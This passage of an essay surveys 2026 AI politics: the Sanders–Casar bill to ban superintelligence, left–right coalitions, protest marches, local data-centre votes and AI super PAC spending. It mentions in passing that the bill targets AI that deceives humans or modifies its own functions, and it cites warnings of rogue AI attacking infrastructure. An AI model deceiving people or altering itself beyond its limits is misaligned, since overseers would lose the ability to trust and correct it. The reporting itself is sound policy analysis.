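No company stopped, and on 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its president said might be powerful enough to count as AGI. The same day, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. In *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, Walker (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban.

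The two men unveiled the bill on 23 September. Their summary, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets out how it would work:

1. Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.
2. Companies would have to pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models.
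3. The agency would monitor advanced systems for dangerous abilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
4. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".
5. The United States would seek agreements to stop superintelligence being built anywhere.

The bill's definition of superintelligence is much wider than the usual one because it includes AI that merely matches people across many tasks, which is closer to AGI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying their own functions. Regulators might read those words to cover models that companies already sell. A hype critic who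 thinks superintelligence is impossible could therefore expect the bill to restrain real companies. Developers would have to submit plans before building an advanced system and get approval before releasing it, which is far more than any of them does now.

Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who thinks the current path will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". But some people who fear superintelligence were more reserved. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited Sanders and Casar with confronting the danger but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". In the House, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler offered a much weaker alternative, the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common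 Dreams, it would have a government standards body publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents.

The Sanders and Casar bill had no number when they unveiled it, and Cappelletti reported that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. If it hasn't passed when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next one.

### Sanders and Bannon on one platform

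On 15 September, between the announcement and the unveiling, Sanders and Trump's former strategist Bannon both spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference on AI legislation. Barrett (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground* that both think unchecked AI is dangerous and that Washington is moving too slowly. The other speakers included Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, America's largest union federation; Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers; and Amy Kremer, who organised the Washington rally held shortly before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

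Janssen (2026), in *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*, described such partnerships as "strange bedfellows". The far-left World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) called this one an alliance with the "fascist right", an objection that applies whether or not AI is dangerous. Appearing together can make both speakers look more respectable on every other subject, and anyone who regards Bannon as a threat to democracy will consider that a serious drawback, even if the appearance helps with AI. The drawback is smaller when people only add their names to a long list of signatures.

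Kremer chairs Humans First, which describes itself as a grassroots conservative group. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that conservative outlets disowned it and others accused it of being a front aligned with the left. It did have a left-wing arm. Alexander McCoy, a Democratic strategist, says on his website that he led that arm before helping to found a successor organisation. This shows the group was recruiting on both sides, but not that its conservative members were insincere.

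Sanders and Bannon both want to slow AI development but would probably disagree about who should enforce the slowdown. The Sanders bill would create a new federal department, while in 2017 Bannon called for the "deconstruction of the administrative state".

### The argument among socialists

Five days before the assembly, the New York City chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America (NYC-DSA) posted on Instagram that "AI alarmism and AI hype are the same story". The post said that both use a science-fiction future to distract people from real harms in the present. According to *Bernie Sanders links Susan Rice to AI safety split* (Powell, 2026), the chapter's Tech Action Working Group wrote the post, which received more than 25,000 likes. One reply called it a "Horrible and dangerous take." Semafor's report on the dispute, *How AI divided New York's democratic socialists* (Capelouto, 2026),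 summarizes it as a disagreement among socialists about why the AI industry is bad, not whether it is.

Alan Dang of the working group defended the post by calling AI "the latest tool of capitalist exploitation". He added that socialists don't trust the companies to write their own regulations. McCoy replied that people worried about superintelligence are also dealing with current harms, and that the abilities of the most advanced models "are not fake or hype".

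Dang's remark about regulation could have come from Sanders, who says that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide humanity's future. They disagree about whether talk of future danger helps their cause. The experiments and polls on public concern give little support to the chapter's claim that such talk makes people forget present harms. It can still cost Sanders allies. Brian Merchant told Understanding AI in the spring that the senator's comments on existential risk were "alienating among certain people on the labor left". (Leigh Phillips, also on the left, defended Sanders in Jacobin.)

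Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the best-known democratic socialist in the House, introduced the data-centre moratorium with Sanders but has avoided taking a position on his proposal to halt AI development. When Axios asked about the proposal for *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), her chief of staff declined to comment. She has warned instead about chatbots that contribute to psychosis and about the economic damage if the AI bubble bursts. Disconnect praises her for this and presents her as the alternative to Sanders. So she and Sanders appear to have quite different ideas of what AI is, even though they sponsored the same bill.

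### Pull the Plug

The British group Pull the Plug opposes the AI industry but does not base its argument on the risk of human extinction. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion, started it in late 2025. They want citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how companies develop AI.

In October 2026 the group's website published *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an attack on the warnings that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation. Jones complains that insiders offered round numbers without evidence and that journalists repeated them. He thinks the public can no longer tell a real danger from publicity for a share sale. He also says there is no evidence that AI is improving itself, which is harder to maintain after METR's findings about Anthropic. He still calls the existential threat "very real, even if not dystopian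 or apocalyptic", and mentions rogue AI that builds bioweapons or attacks infrastructure. He objects to exaggeration because it makes people take these risks less seriously.

Pull the Plug has also campaigned with people who do fear extinction. On 28 February 2026 it organised a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google with PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt development of the most advanced AI. About 300 people came, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes illustrators who feared for their work, people worried about data centres and their water use, and a computer scientist who doubted that today's models could cause a catastrophe but still worried about extinction. Lurken said both sides had good points and neither had to exclude the other.

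The partners had different demands. One was for a citizens' assembly, while PauseAI (2026) told the press that the marchers wanted chief executives to publicly support a pause. The speeches caused more trouble. Understanding AI reports that Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears extinction, called most of them "frankly dumb" and wrote that the march felt like generic left-wing hostility to technology companies. A hype critic who attended, sayyesdono, made the opposite complaint in a post on a personal blog, *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, portraying the speakers as promoters of AI hype and their talk of a transformative technology as the "worst possible popular front".

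Two unhappy marchers may not be representative of all 300, and PauseAI's British branch considers the march a great success in coalition building. But both unhappy marchers took the other side's message to be the message of the whole event. This can happen at any joint march, because the speakers have to explain why everyone is there.

Three weeks later, organisers in San Francisco took a narrower approach with their "Stop the AI Race" march, asking companies to commit to a pause if all their competitors did the same. Michaël Trazzi, the head organiser, said he wanted a demand that company leaders and employees could support, rather than the largest possible anti-AI protest. About 200 people came, most of them worried about AI taking over, though several speakers talked about chatbots encouraging teenagers to kill themselves.

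### Data centres

These marches were small. In September 2025 hundreds of people attended a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan (population about 8,000), to discuss a single data centre. More than a hundred spoke against it, and the meeting ran past two in the morning. The developer later withdrew the project.

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez tried to turn this local anger into national policy. Their bill of March 2026 would stop construction of AI data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public. The conditions for lifting the moratorium include government approval of AI products, measures against job losses and union labour on construction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. Sanders' office says in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* that the purpose is "to ensure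 the safety of humanity". One forecaster gave the bill a "less than zero" chance of passing. Like the superintelligence bill, it lapses in January unless Congress acts first.

Local campaigns have done far better. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, almost 20 of them in Ohio. The industry lost all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. The votes fit a national poll from the summer that Gage cites, in which 61% of voters opposed a data centre near their home and 14% supported one.

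In Howell nearly two thirds of the speakers mentioned water, and other campaigns concentrate on electricity bills, so these campaigns shouldn't be counted as votes on either hype or extinction. Some AI safety advocates think the water complaint is greatly exaggerated, and Understanding AI agrees, though it says data centres do use a lot of electricity. In an alliance with these campaigns, those advocates would have to either say that the water complaint is exaggerated and annoy their new allies, or keep quiet about something they believe is false.

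The construction unions are another obstacle, since their members want the jobs. The AFL-CIO has not settled on a single AI policy, although its president spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly. It is also unclear whether local bans on data centres slow the development of AI. When residents of Matthews, North Carolina, opposed a project, the developer proposed a similar one a hundred miles to the north. OpenAI has announced a very large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Moving a project satisfies neighbours who wanted quiet and clean water, but it does very little for people who fear superintelligence.

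### The money

The two groups have unequal resources in elections. In her post-election edition, Gage (2026) counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs, which can spend without limit on campaigns but may not donate to candidates. Groups that want more regulation spent $44.4 million, AI promoters' groups spent $27.9 million, and AI ethics organisations spent nothing. The largest pro-regulation network, Public First, relies heavily on Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm.

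| Network | Main backers | Record in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (promoters) | Andreessen, Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman | Lost all three competitive general-election races it entered |
| Public First (AI safety) | Anthropic and some of its staff | Its Democrats won, and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together (populists) | AI company employees, unions of teachers and professors, Democratic donors | All their targets lost |

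Gage credits the populists with eleven defeats out of eleven, but both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, and counting him once leaves ten targets. Nearly all were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. As Gage warns, it is hard to separate the effect of the money from that of the wave.

Money could not guarantee a win for the safety side either. In a Democratic primary in New York, safety groups spent $21.3 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI safety bill. A promoters' group spent $8.2 million against him, and he lost 39% to 35%. Some on the left had distrusted him. Dollars & Sense's *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard* accuses Bores of quietly opposing rules on ordinary uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a mortgage, while campaigning on his ability to rein in the most advanced models. In another primary, in North Carolina, a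 super PAC led by the safety advocate Brad Carson backed Valerie Foushee, who narrowly beat the candidate Sanders had endorsed.

According to Semafor's *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC*, progressives want to make AI money such a liability that candidates refuse it. Support from AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobby, has already become a liability in Democratic primaries. Such a refusal would hurt Public First as well as Leading the Future. Gallagher (2026), in *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire*, warns against letting AI companies pay for safety campaigns when they want to shape regulation in their own favour.

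A senior adviser to Guardrails Alliance, who had managed Zohran Mamdani's general-election campaign for mayor of New York, raised the same problem on LessWrong in November. In *I was Zohran’s campaign manager*, themayadecline (2026) argues that any law strong enough to reduce existential risk will also reduce AI companies' profits, so campaigners should expect both OpenAI and Anthropic to oppose it. The author concludes that safety campaigners should treat their cause as a fight against corporate power and learn from the populist left. Guardrails Alliance is an example of how this could work, since AI company employees and teachers' unions both fund it. The argument gives the two groups good reasons to oppose the same companies, but it doesn't address what to do when a law would help with one danger and not the other.

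### Who wants what

The two groups agree most on measures that would expose what companies are doing. They also want companies to pay for the harm they cause.

| Demand | Hype critics | Existential-risk community |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | For; they especially want to know what data companies use | For; they especially want to see test results and safety plans |
| Outside audits | Divided; some think audits too weak | For, though many want government to enforce them |
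| Whistleblower protection | For, in the case of Narayanan and Kapoor | For, in the case of the *AI 2027* team |
| Liability | For | For |
| Limits on data centres | Mostly for | Divided; limits may slow training or just move it |
| Ban on superintelligence | Divided; Torres wants a moratorium on AI research, while others think a ban endorses a fantasy | Divided; Yudkowsky and Soares want one, and the Alliance for Secure AI has not endorsed the Sanders bill |

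There is less agreement on audits than Arnold and Toner suggest. Sarah Myers West, who helps run the AI Now Institute, objected when Senate leaders made audits a priority. In the institute's *Big Tech moves fast, DC doesn't*, she calls them "a fairly weak foundation" because under-resourced auditors would have to police multibillion-dollar technology companies. She would probably accept audits as one part of a stricter law, but would have more reason to reject them if Congress offered them instead of such a law.

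### When they act together

The two groups have worked together best when they wanted to stop something. A senator could vote against the moratorium on state AI laws without saying which of those laws were good, and a voter in Ohio could reject a data centre without having a theory of intelligence. The timing also helped, because the moratorium's promoters put it into a bill that Congress was about to vote on, which left opponents no time to argue over their reasons.

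Cooperation becomes harder when the partners have to explain themselves in public, as the London marchers found, or choose a candidate, and it is hardest when they have to bargain. In *The flood*, Leicht considers a deal in which Congress would pass narrow AI safety rules in return for overriding state laws. He thinks most of the coalition against the override, including child-safety groups, unions and populists, would never accept it. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years might gladly give up a state law on hiring software to get federal inspectors into Anthropic and OpenAI, but the people rejected by that software would lose their protection and get nothing they had asked for.

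The same problem arises in reverse. Congress could offer strong privacy rules and a ban on deepfakes in exchange for no limits on training advanced models. Many hype critics would have good reason to accept, and Yudkowsky would regard the deal as a disaster. Safety advocates have so far mostly avoided deals that divide the coalition. Leicht notes that they opposed a bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. He thinks the bill was unlikely to pass anyway but might have attracted more support if safety advocates had not opposed it. He worries that politicians who try to compromise will decide it isn't worth the trouble.

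Such offers may become more common. More than 40 House seats are changing hands, so the Congress that meets in January 2027 will have many new members. In an exit poll from the election they won, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice.
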